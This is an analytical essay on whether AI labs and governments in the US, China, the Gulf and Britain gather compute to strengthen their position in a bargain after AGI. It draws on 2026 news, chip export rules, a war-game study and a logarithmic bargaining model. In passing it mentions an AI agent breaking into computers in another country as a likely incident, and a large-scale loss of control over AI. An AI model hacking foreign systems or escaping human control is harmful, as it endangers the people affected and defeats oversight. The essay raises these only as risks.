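On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. No incident had prompted the decision. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were to follow. Smaller experiments continued. A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass humans.

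Delaying training by six weeks is a significant concession if rivals are only a few months behind. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* cites METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, six weeks would bring about as much progress as twelve weeks had a year earlier. A company that thought its position at the arrival of AGI would settle everything should be reluctant to give up that time.

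Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of the delay, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training begins. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before its shares went on sale. It listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic changed its schedule in some way, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

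Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16% on the day of the essay. The increase isn't proof that investors approved of the delay, because index funds had to buy the shares that day regardless.

Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable, and Amodei also wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Such a rule would keep a careful company from losing ground to domestic rivals, but it would not stop any of them from gathering capacity. A company that postpones a training run keeps its chips and can go on buying more, so companies could compete just as hard for compute even if their models improved more slowly.

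### How much of the spending revenue explains

Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, 77% more than in 2025. In July Amazon raised its plan to about $220 billion, according to Fortune, and SiliconANGLE reported that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion. Some of this money pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

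Much of the demand for compute comes from customers. An AI company earns money by running its models on chips, so a shortage of compute limits what it can sell. Clubic reported in May that Anthropic had planned capacity for tenfold revenue growth in a year, but that revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80 times in the first quarter. A single unnamed source told Reuters that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Axios, also relying on unnamed sources, put OpenAI's near $70 billion in September. Companies growing anywhere near this fast would want more data centres whatever they believed about AGI.

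As in the arming model, an owner sacrifices little by building capacity that earns back most of its cost. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and its owner expects customers to pay $9 billion in today's money. Only the remaining $1 billion needs another explanation. The owner might be spending it to gain a stronger position in a later settlement, but might also want the chips for safety research or fear that a rival would otherwise get them.

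The test is harder to apply to an optimistic company, because one that expects a market of $30 trillion can describe almost any loss today as an investment in future sales. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares in November. The Week quotes the writer Jasmine Sun, who thinks the company will use the money to buy enough compute to reach recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI can build better versions of itself, before its rivals do. Getting there first would serve profit or dominance at least as well as bargaining.

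Internal documents could separate these motives better than essays can. The clearest evidence of a bargaining motive would be a board paper approving a data centre that directors expected to lose money, on the grounds that it would strengthen the company in later talks with governments or rivals. Minutes comparing expected sales with the cost of electricity and chips would suggest a commercial motive. Even a prospectus is more useful than a speech, since investors can sue over false statements. The risks that Tech Trenches quotes from Anthropic's prospectus concern competitors and revenue.

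A company's behaviour could also reveal a bargaining motive. It might turn away profitable customers for years to keep chips in reserve, even though it had no research planned for those chips, or buy power stations far beyond any forecast of its own demand. It might hurry to finish loss-making sites before the date when governments planned to count each party's compute. Now that Anthropic has public shareholders, it must publish regular accounts, which will make it easier to see whether its spending on compute pays.

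## The United States and China in 2026

Any settlement after AGI would have to involve the American and Chinese governments, whatever the companies wanted. President Donald Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. American officials often mentioned their country's lead in AI, sometimes as the way to win a race and sometimes as the reason China was willing to talk. Nobody on either side appears to have said publicly that capacity gathered now would decide how the two countries divide anything after AGI.

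### The Beijing summit in May

The two governments were already bargaining over technology in the autumn of 2025. Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* lists the terms of the deal Trump and Xi made in Busan, South Korea. China suspended new export controls on rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The United States postponed an export rule aimed at affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies until November 2026. Each side temporarily eased a restriction that hurt the other, and their leverage in current talks explains this exchange without any theory about AGI.

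AI came up when Trump visited Beijing in May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two "AI superpowers" would draw up a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. Bessent said such talks were possible "because we are in the lead" and doubted that they would be happening if China were as far ahead (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). He also called keeping the lead "of utmost importance" and wanted to write American practices and values into the rules before spreading them to the world (AsiaOne, *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*).

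This is the year's clearest official statement that strength in AI gets a country better terms. But Bessent was talking about safety rules for existing models, where the two governments already had similar interests. His wish to write the rules and then spread them is also closer to the American plans to lead first and offer terms afterwards than to a settlement in which rivals each take a share.

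The official texts were more reserved. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, neither government's account explicitly mentioned their rivalry over technology. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai thought the meeting had nevertheless given AI a more practical place in the two countries' strategic dialogue. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, however, the sociologist Junmin Wang called the summit almost unfruitful on science and technology.

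Over the summer, Chinese state media and commentators reversed Bessent's explanation, claiming that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared that China was pulling ahead, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July (Asia Times, 2026). Both accounts attribute the talks to one side's strength, but they disagree about which side. If each government believes that its position will improve with time, neither has much reason to accept fixed shares soon.

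### The September agreement

Xi came to Washington on 24 September. DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* quotes him as saying that the two countries had "the capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control. Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave the matter "exactly where it is".

The United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explains that Trump prefers "super intelligence" because "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. American documents therefore use the phrase for AI of every kind, so it isn't evidence that the governments were discussing systems that far exceed people. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American phrase but continued to say "artificial intelligence"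 itself, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the governments had not said which incidents the channel would cover or what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that one likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. He said both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents. Both the weaker and the stronger side can benefit from such a channel without more compute, since each wants to know whether an attack on its hospitals was an accident.

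CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump put the American lead at a year or more and refused to slow down. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said. These remarks are closest to the dominance motive, because a president who planned to bargain with the lead would have to be willing to give some of it up, and Trump said he was not.

Unlike the superpowers that favoured a nuclear freeze when they were ahead, Trump rejected any limits on AI, which makes sense if he expected the US lead to grow or wanted the economic growth. China also had a reason to wait. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a discussion covered by VOA that China was still close enough to believe it could catch up.

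### Bessent's speech and the November chip rule

Bessent set out the plans for the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He presented the dialogue as protection against shared risks and misunderstandings, but warned against "illusions" about the two sides' differences. Unlike the reports from May, reports of this speech do not say that he credited the American lead for the talks.

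On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced new restrictions on Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a summary by the law firm Katten, says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. The Treasury, under Bessent, was therefore working on the restrictions while it prepared a dialogue with China.

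Chinese companies cannot buy the best American chips, but they have been able to rent them in foreign data centres. The new rule requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other restricted countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure that American export rules use. Nvidia's H200 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H200s, a small data centre by current standards.

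The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes how the rule tries to prevent evasion. Regulators add together data centres that share work, and they count access through intermediaries. A data centre that already has the chips needs permission to start renting that much power to Chinese companies. Suppliers also need licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though companies with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement.

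Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented foreign capacity could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. In an invented example, the United States has 75 units of compute and China has 25, a quarter of which it rents abroad. If each country's share of a settlement matched its share of compute, losing everything it rented would reduce China's share from 25% to 20%, or to just under 19% if American companies took over the rented chips.

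The rule could thus improve American terms in a later settlement even if nobody who wrote it had one in mind. The Commerce Department gave a narrower purpose, to stop companies from getting around existing controls. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* connects the rule to a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power and may have diverted Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with the law. The scandal had embarrassed the Commerce Department, which is a simpler reason to act in November than putting pressure on Xi, though the rule did take effect on the day he met Trump.

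Trump seems to have held other measures back. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* cites American media reports that he had postponed tougher chip limits, and quotes him as saying that just before a visit is not when "you want to insult China". He may have been keeping a threat in reserve, which is a normal way to bargain, or just being courteous to his host.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. China's official account is the state news agency Xinhua's report *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"; 杨 and 王, 2026). In it, Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. Trump names superintelligence, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. The two agree to write an action plan for their relationship.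 The account doesn't mention chips or the military use of AI.

Trump told NBC that both sides favoured at least some minimum limits on AI, but when asked what the minimum was, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026) in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, a report from the Hong Kong news site HK01. Talk of "minimum guardrails" is based only on these undefined limits.

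The next day Bessent said more specifically that the leaders had agreed that humans should take part in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not conduct major military actions on its own. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden had affirmed a similar principle for the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding appears broader, but so far the only evidence for it is the American account. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would work, who would check it or which actions count as major.

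Even a precise version of the understanding that humans should be involved in military AI decisions would restrict how the two armed forces use AI, not how much they have. Bessent makes the same distinction in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, where he insists that the understanding has nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. This is a defensive reason for wanting capacity, and any government might give a similar reason for wanting any weapon.

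Trump spoke both for and against limits on AI. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he announced "joint guardrails" on 20 November and said at the same press conference that "whoever wins SI wins". He told Fox News that he would accept reasonable rules, but not if they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". In his APEC speech, quoted in Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, he opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI. He was arguing for winning a race and protecting a valuable industry, neither of which requires a settlement.

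The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne expects them to discuss tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which runs out on 10 January. They could also discuss the chip rule. The Commerce Department is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January, and data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until about mid-February to get licences. China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures if Washington goes ahead with the rule.

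### Chip exports as a bargaining counter

The H200 is an odd bargaining counter, because the United States offered it and China largely turned it down. By May Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of these chips each, according to *美中將設立AI安全機制 健全發展* (2026) in Taiwan's Liberty Times. That would have allowed sales of up to 750,000 chips, about a thousand times the amount that triggers a licence under the November rule, but Beijing had not let the companies buy any. In November Bessent still described "a paucity of orders", which he attributed to China's effort to build its own chips.

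This behaviour is hard to reconcile with the idea that China wants compute as a bargaining chip, at least over the next few years. A government that expected an early settlement, with shares based on compute, should have bought every chip on offer. The Chinese government apparently thought it more important to give its own chip makers customers and to avoid depending on a supplier that could cut it off. That policy could still help China in a settlement decades away, when a domestic industry would matter more than a stock of old chips.

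The refusal may also have hurt China less than it seems. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher whom Singh quotes, claims that DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are better than the H200 and which the United States bars China from buying. If he is right, Chinese companies had other ways to get compute, so Beijing had less need for the legal one.

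American policy doesn't follow a single motive either. If Washington wanted only to keep China weak, it would not have cleared hundreds of thousands of H200s for sale. Trump has suggested he might allow sales of Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. Selling older chips while withholding the newest earns money for American companies and preserves the American lead, which suits a government that cares about both. The Treasury and the Commerce Department openly disagreed about how strict to be, so some of the inconsistency may come from that dispute rather than from strategy.

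A threat to withhold chips is useful only as long as the other side wants them. Chinese commentators argue that more restrictions will only speed up China's move to its own chips. To the extent that they are right, the American threat will lose value each year, which gives Washington a reason to bargain it away in trade talks now. However, the gap in capacity that the restrictions leave behind could last until a settlement after AGI.

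Trump openly says when he sees something as a bargaining chip. He suspended an arms package for Taiwan worth about $14 billion and called it a "very good negotiating chip", DNA India reports. He has described the lead in AI, however, as something to keep. His choice of words is limited evidence, but the contrast suggests that he sees the lead as the goal rather than something to trade.

### How far Beijing is pursuing AGI

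A government that does not expect AGI will not build up capacity for a settlement after it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress in April that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI and want to use AI as a general-purpose technology, from chips to applications (Chan 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). American Affairs describes this as the most influential view in China and compares it to how one might think about electricity. It also describes another group that aims for AGI through robots and self-driving cars that learn from the physical world. This group's ideas appear in China's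 current five-year plan.

Chinese official statements fit this picture. Xi's remarks in September and November 2026 were about human control, safety and public welfare. A year earlier he had proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation to set rules and make AI a "public good", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. A country that is behind has an interest in rules that do not reward strength, so the proposal could be a bargaining position. The proposal also helps China win friends among poorer countries, so China would have reason to make it even without a bargaining motive.

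Two Chinese scholars who commented on the Shenzhen meeting also had more immediate concerns, and neither mentioned a race that would end in a division of power. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Zhu Feng of Nanjing University takes strategic competition as given and worries that domestic politics could come to control the relationship. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University would judge the summits by whether they produce working arrangements that do not need the two presidents to step in each time.

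This evidence concerns public positions, and much of it comes from American analysts. A government secretly racing for AGI would have reason to say the same things. Some Chinese companies aim for AGI, including DeepSeek, whose founder has said so in interviews. A country that treats AI like electricity still builds power stations, chip factories and robots, all of which would count as capacity later, so China could arrive at a settlement in a strong position without having planned for one.

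### Whether AGI would turn into power

CNAS also questions whether AGI would settle the contest. The country that built it first would still have to use it for important tasks, and do them more cheaply than it could by other means. The report names five ways AGI could shift power between the two countries: faster economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, a large-scale loss of control over AI, and political upheaval at home. The last two could weaken the country that built AGI first.

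If this is right, an American lead of about a year in models would improve the United States' disagreement point (what it would get without a settlement) less than one might expect. Growth needs factories and energy as well as intelligence, and new weapons have to be manufactured. China is strong in manufacturing and has been adding electricity supply quickly. This weakens the dominance motive, as gradual progress in AI would. It also means that many kinds of capacity besides compute would affect the terms of a settlement.

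CNAS describes its method as informed speculation. It considers four phases, from both countries pursuing AGI to both having it, and makes nine recommendations to the United States, including putting AGI on the agenda of its talks with China, running an exercise on when it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and preparing to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. None of the nine concerns how the two countries would divide resources once both had AGI. Even specialists who assume AGI is imminent are advising the government on how to compete and avoid disaster, which makes it less likely that its leaders are working towards a settlement.

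### Acting on the argument without voicing it

Leaders might still be following this argument without saying so. A president who promises to win has little to gain from telling voters that he expects to share, and a government that admitted it was building data centres to get better terms would encourage its rival to do the same. Some American officials have thought about AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the export controls of October 2022 partly to Jason Matheny, who had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford, and reports that senior members of the Biden administration grew concerned about AGI after ChatGPT appeared. Their concern does not show that they had a plan for dividing the world after AGI, and they served a different president.

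Ordinary rivalry explains the same conduct with fewer assumptions. The United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union for four decades, and Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963. Neither step depended on expectations about what would follow a future invention. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) places the race for AGI within a broader strategic competition. Governments that distrust each other and want to be safe and rich would restrict chip sales, boast about their lead and warn each other of accidents even if they thought AGI was impossible.

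A bargaining motive would be more plausible if the two governments began to argue about which capacity a settlement should count. They might demand figures for each other's total compute, propose a baseline date, or object to data centres because they would distort a later division. The naval powers argued this way over the battleship Mutsu in 1921. In 2026 the two governments were arguing about who could buy or rent which chips that year.

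Changing the division rule may do little to slow the build-up. If the United States and China are building for security and profit, they would still have most of their reasons to build even with a credible promise of fixed shares.

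## Countries that buy compute without expecting to win

Unlike the United States and China, smaller countries cannot hope to build AGI first, so those that buy compute must want it for other reasons, such as profit, protection, prestige, better public services or a stronger position in a settlement after AGI. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Britain all have large programmes, but none appears to have said publicly that it is preparing for such a settlement.

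### The Gulf states

In May 2025 President Trump brokered a deal to build the largest group of AI data centres outside the United States, on a ten-square-mile site in Abu Dhabi. According to Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025), the site will eventually hold 5 gigawatts of data centres. G42, a state-backed Emirati company, is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI and several other foreign partners. It was due to start operating in 2026, probably with 100,000 Nvidia chips.

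In November 2026, *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, by the research group Epoch AI, still listed the project as under construction. Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt in early 2028, with the computing power of about two million H100s, an older Nvidia chip that analysts use for comparison. It thinks G42 will probably own the chips and OpenAI will use them.

For most of this time the US government decided how many chips the Emiratis could have. It issued the first licences in October 2025, but only for chips that American companies would operate in the UAE (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*). A month later it let G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's leading AI company, each buy the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips if they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (quoted in Bloomberg, *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions*,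 2025). G42 had wanted 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had talked of 600,000 over three years.

Those larger figures come from Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), which also describes a July 2026 rule change. The Commerce Department moved the UAE into the same export category as long-standing NATO allies, so G42 can now buy advanced chips without the earlier conditions. Saudi Arabia did not get the same upgrade. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become an American company, owned mostly by American investors. A government that wanted the chips for its own bargaining power would be unlikely to give up ownership of the company that holds them.

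Outsiders discuss protection more than any other Emirati motive. Just Security mentions speculation that Gulf states hoped their AI deals would keep Washington committed to their defence even after oil mattered less. That would be a kind of bargaining, but with a protector and over present security. The war with Iran has made that strategy look less promising. After American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE on 1 March 2026, and Amazon's servers there were still offline in July. Iran has also threatened Stargate UAE.

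Profit is the other obvious motive, because the Gulf has cheap energy and builds quickly. Before the war, developers in the UAE took about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data centre, slightly less than in the United States. Just Security calculates that a six-month delay, more expensive construction and war insurance would probably push returns below American ones. If the Emiratis keep building at full speed despite poor returns, profit will become a weaker explanation, but they could still be building for prestige or because of money already spent.

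### Britain

Britain's programme is much smaller but better documented. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) commits up to £2 billion by 2030. Over half of this will expand the AI Research Resource, a set of public supercomputers, from 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS. (One exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second.) Up to £750 million more will pay for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh. *UK public-sector AI compute*, an unofficial online map, showed 22 exaFLOPS in mid-2026, so nearly all of the expansion was still to come.

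Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote in his foreword to the roadmap that countries able to build and direct first-rate compute "will shape the future of AI, not just consume it". This is the nearest any of the three governments comes to claiming that compute gives a country a say in decisions about AI. Kyle did not specify who else would have a say or what the decisions would be. The roadmap's other reasons are scientific research, economic growth, defence and the health service. Computer Weekly's *UK government plans to ramp up sovereign computer capacity* adds the aim of relying less on foreign computing power, which is a security motive.

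The size of Britain's planned expansion is also evidence against a bargaining motive. The roadmap predicts that demand for frontier AI compute will grow 10,000-fold by the end of the decade, while Britain plans to expand its main public resource 20-fold. If supply kept up with that demand, Britain's public machines would be 500 times smaller relative to the frontier than they are now. Even if the frontier grew only 100-fold, they would be five times smaller relative to it. A government that expected its share of a settlement after AGI to depend on its share of compute would have noticed that this plan left it further behind.

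Public supercomputers also wear out or become obsolete. When the government published the roadmap, most of Britain's public research systems had 18 months or less of working life left. A country that wanted to bring compute to a settlement in, say, 2035 would have to replace every machine it owns today at least once.

The British government controls who uses its machines. It guarantees time on them to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and to a unit that supports British AI companies. But it plans to rent some capacity from cloud companies and to let private partners build and perhaps run some of the new supercomputers. The more it relies on these companies, the less of the 420 exaFLOPS it could redirect in a crisis.

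### Chips that another government can cut off

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) proposes separate measures for a country's national power in AI, which depends on all the computing power it can use, and its AI sovereignty, which is the fraction of that power it controls itself. The paper compares AI to military aircraft. An air force can buy excellent planes abroad, but it will always depend on a foreign supplier, and an air force that flies from another country's airfields can lose access to them.

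Clancy and Naugle count an H100 as 4 petaFLOPS (0.004 exaFLOPS), so Britain's 2030 target equals roughly 105,000 of these chips. By this measure, Stargate UAE would have about 19 times as much compute as Britain's public programme, but the UAE would have much less sovereignty over it if an American company uses the chips and Americans come to own G42.

Whether such chips strengthen a country's bargaining position depends on whom it is bargaining with. In an invented example, a small country's chips would raise what it could expect without a settlement by ten points if they kept running. In the simple version of Nash's solution, its share would then rise by five points. If the country is bargaining with the United States, and there is only a 30% chance that the chips would stay useful once the United States turned hostile, the gain falls to one and a half points. Against a neighbour that the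 United States also opposes, the country could expect the full five points.

Washington has the most control over the chips before they are delivered. American suppliers already needed licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, and the November chip rule added five more, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). A later administration could also revoke the UAE's new status. Soliman's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the Gulf approvals as part of an American policy of "Compute Diplomacy", so Washington, too, regards the chips as a source of influence.

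Washington's advantage is smaller once the chips have been delivered. The November rule also covers chips already installed abroad, but it creates only a legal duty, and the chips would keep working if their owner ignored it. Washington could respond with sanctions and refuse to supply replacements. In a negotiation held within a year or two, the installed chips might matter more than the licence. After five or ten years, the country that makes the replacements would have the advantage.

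The UAE also has some leverage over its American partners. AI companies are short of compute now, so a country with spare electricity and fast construction can ask for investment, better prices or looser rules in return. Just Security expects the July decision to give the UAE more influence over American AI policy. If OpenAI came to depend on data centres in Abu Dhabi, the Emiratis could threaten to switch them off, which would worsen both sides' disagreement points. This leverage shrinks as companies finish data centres elsewhere, and it may be gone by the time anyone negotiates over AGI.

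### What happened to weak players in Intelligence Rising

People have acted out a settlement after AGI in Intelligence Rising, the war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, though no country has yet gone through one. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions of the game played between September 2020 and July 2024.

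Players divide into four teams, two for governments (the United States and China) and two for technology companies. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions of almost any kind and decides how to spend its research capacity. It makes these choices before it knows what the other teams are doing, and may keep some of its choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often with dice, and keeps track of each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic power. The most advanced technology in the game is roughly AGI, and a team that deploys it must roll dice to determine whether it is safe.

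In the games, all the teams tried to gather researchers, data and compute. Several teams often reached AGI in the same final turn, so nobody won outright. Races often led to negotiations near the end, but the players were under time pressure and usually failed to find terms that satisfied both governments. When they did agree to slow down or work together, at least one team usually cheated.

None of the four teams represented a smaller country. The designers had tried adding other players in early, loosely structured games, before the 43 they analysed. Players who had no advanced AI research capacity, and no authority to govern those who did, found little they could do and rarely changed the outcome. Gruetzemacher and colleagues defend the choice of four teams on these grounds, though they think a larger game with more countries would be worthwhile.

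This seems to support governments that buy compute to avoid being ignored, but it compares players who had advanced capacity with players who had none, and most buyers will end up in between. The games offer no evidence that rivals with tens of millions of chips would listen to a country with a hundred thousand. Countries may also be able to have influence without compute, since authority over AI developers was enough to make a player matter in the games.

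A game like this can uncover moves planners have overlooked and let people feel how quickly trust breaks down, but it can't show how likely any outcome is. The three facilitators helped design Intelligence Rising, decided what players' actions achieved and then wrote up the lessons. If they believed small countries were powerless, their rulings could have made those countries powerless in the game. They had completed reports for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players lived in Europe or North America, and many were working or training in AI, so they may have had weak intuitions about how the governments in Abu Dhabi or Delhi would behave.

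### Watching the neighbours

Clancy and Naugle describe how a country could be drawn into a race without any plan for a settlement. In their model, a diagram of causes and effects, demand for AI reveals a shortage of chips, electricity, water or skilled workers. The country invests to fill the gap, and the new capacity creates more demand. Without intervention, growth slows when one of these inputs runs out.

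If leaders start to judge their country's capacity against a rival's, every increase on one side looks like a shortage on the other, and an arms race may follow. Each side can also try to hold the other back, for instance by attacking its data centres or encouraging local opposition to them.

Suppose two neighbours each have 100 units of compute and need 150 for their hospitals, banks and armies. If they build for their own needs, both stop at 150. If each wants 10% more than the other, the first expands to 110, the second to 121, the first to 133, and so on until one runs out of money or electricity.

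The model is qualitative and contains no simulation, so it can't show how likely such a race is or how far it would go. It also assumes that a country's power in AI follows from its total computing capacity, which is the belief most likely to start the race. There are at least hints of this kind of rivalry in the Gulf. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for the status that the UAE received in July. But they could want it simply to compete for the same customers, and countries could race over status or security without expecting a bargain after AGI.

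### Chokepoints, rules and coalitions

A small country may get more influence from supplying something that others cannot easily replace than from buying chips, which leaves it dependent on a supply chain that someone else controls. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so AI projects around the world depend on the Netherlands whether or not it owns a large data centre.

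Chokepoints have their own dangers. In about a third of the most recent Intelligence Rising games, competition for compute led China to seize Taiwan's chip factories. Chip supply disruptions in the games also slowed AI but didn't stop it. Advanced AI might help other countries copy a scarce machine, so a chokepoint that is valuable today could disappear shortly before a settlement.

Regulation costs less than compute and can also give a country influence. The European Union can set conditions for any company that wants to sell AI to its 450 million people, even without a frontier model of its own. This influence lasts only as long as companies want those customers. After AGI, a company or state whose AIs ran its mines and factories might not care much about losing them. Britain and France also have nuclear weapons, which would probably improve their disagreement points (what they would get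 if no settlement were reached) more than a few hundred exaFLOPS of compute would, unless superintelligence made the weapons useless.

Countries could also pool what they have. A state with 1% of the world's compute is easy to ignore, but ten such states together would have 10%, and perhaps several chokepoints. They would, however, have to stay together when a superpower offered one of them a better deal. In July 2026 the UAE obtained on its own what its neighbours still want, so it now has little reason to wait for them.

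## Agreeing now on shares of future resources

Governments that buy compute today have no assurance of what they would get after AGI if they stopped. A treaty signed before AGI could assure them of a share of future resources. If building more capacity could not change those shares, governments would no longer have a reason to build it for bargaining power, though they could still want it for profit or security. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues for an early treaty between the United States and China, but leaves open how the two should set their shares.

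### What a guaranteed share is worth

In Forethought's example, each side controls 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Forethought assumes that each side's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Winning is therefore worth 4 and losing is worth 0.

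If p is the American chance of winning, racing is worth 4p to the United States. The certainty equivalent, which is the guaranteed amount worth just as much, is 10 to the power 4p. At even odds that is only 100 units, so each side would swap its even chance of 10,000 units for any guarantee above 100. An equal division would give each side 5,000. It takes 200 units in total to match the value of racing for both sides, which leaves a surplus of 9,800, or 98% of the total.

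The surplus shrinks as one side pulls ahead. If the United States has a 90% chance of winning, it needs at least 3,981 units and China needs about 3, so the surplus falls to 60% of the total. At 99%, it falls to 8.8%. Some deal is still better for both sides than a race, but China would get little from it.

These large gains depend on the assumption that each side values resources logarithmically. Two sides that valued resources in proportion to their amount, like the paperclip AI in Alexander's essay, would gain nothing from a deal in this model. The model leaves out war and accidents, which would make a race worse for everyone and a deal more attractive.

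Both sides must also roughly agree on each side's odds of winning. If each thought it had a 95% chance, they would together demand about 12,600 units, more than the 10,000 available. This could be a problem, since in 2026 Bessent and Chinese state media each attributed the AI talks to their own side's strength.

### Why Forethought would sign early

Forethought assumes that both sides keep a shared best estimate of the odds. If they expected the American chance to rise next year, they would already have raised their estimate. So they expect next year's odds to equal this year's on average, though the odds will move one way or the other. A move away from parity reduces the surplus by more than an equal move towards parity increases it, so waiting reduces the surplus on average.

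The effect of a delay is easy to calculate from Forethought's formulas, though Forethought gives no figures for it. Suppose the odds are even today and one side will have a 90% chance of winning in a year, but neither knows which. If they sign today and divide the surplus equally, each gets 5,000 units. If they wait, the favoured side will get about 6,989 and the other about 3,011. The average is still 5,000, but with logarithmic utility each side values the gamble only as much as a guaranteed 4,590 or so.

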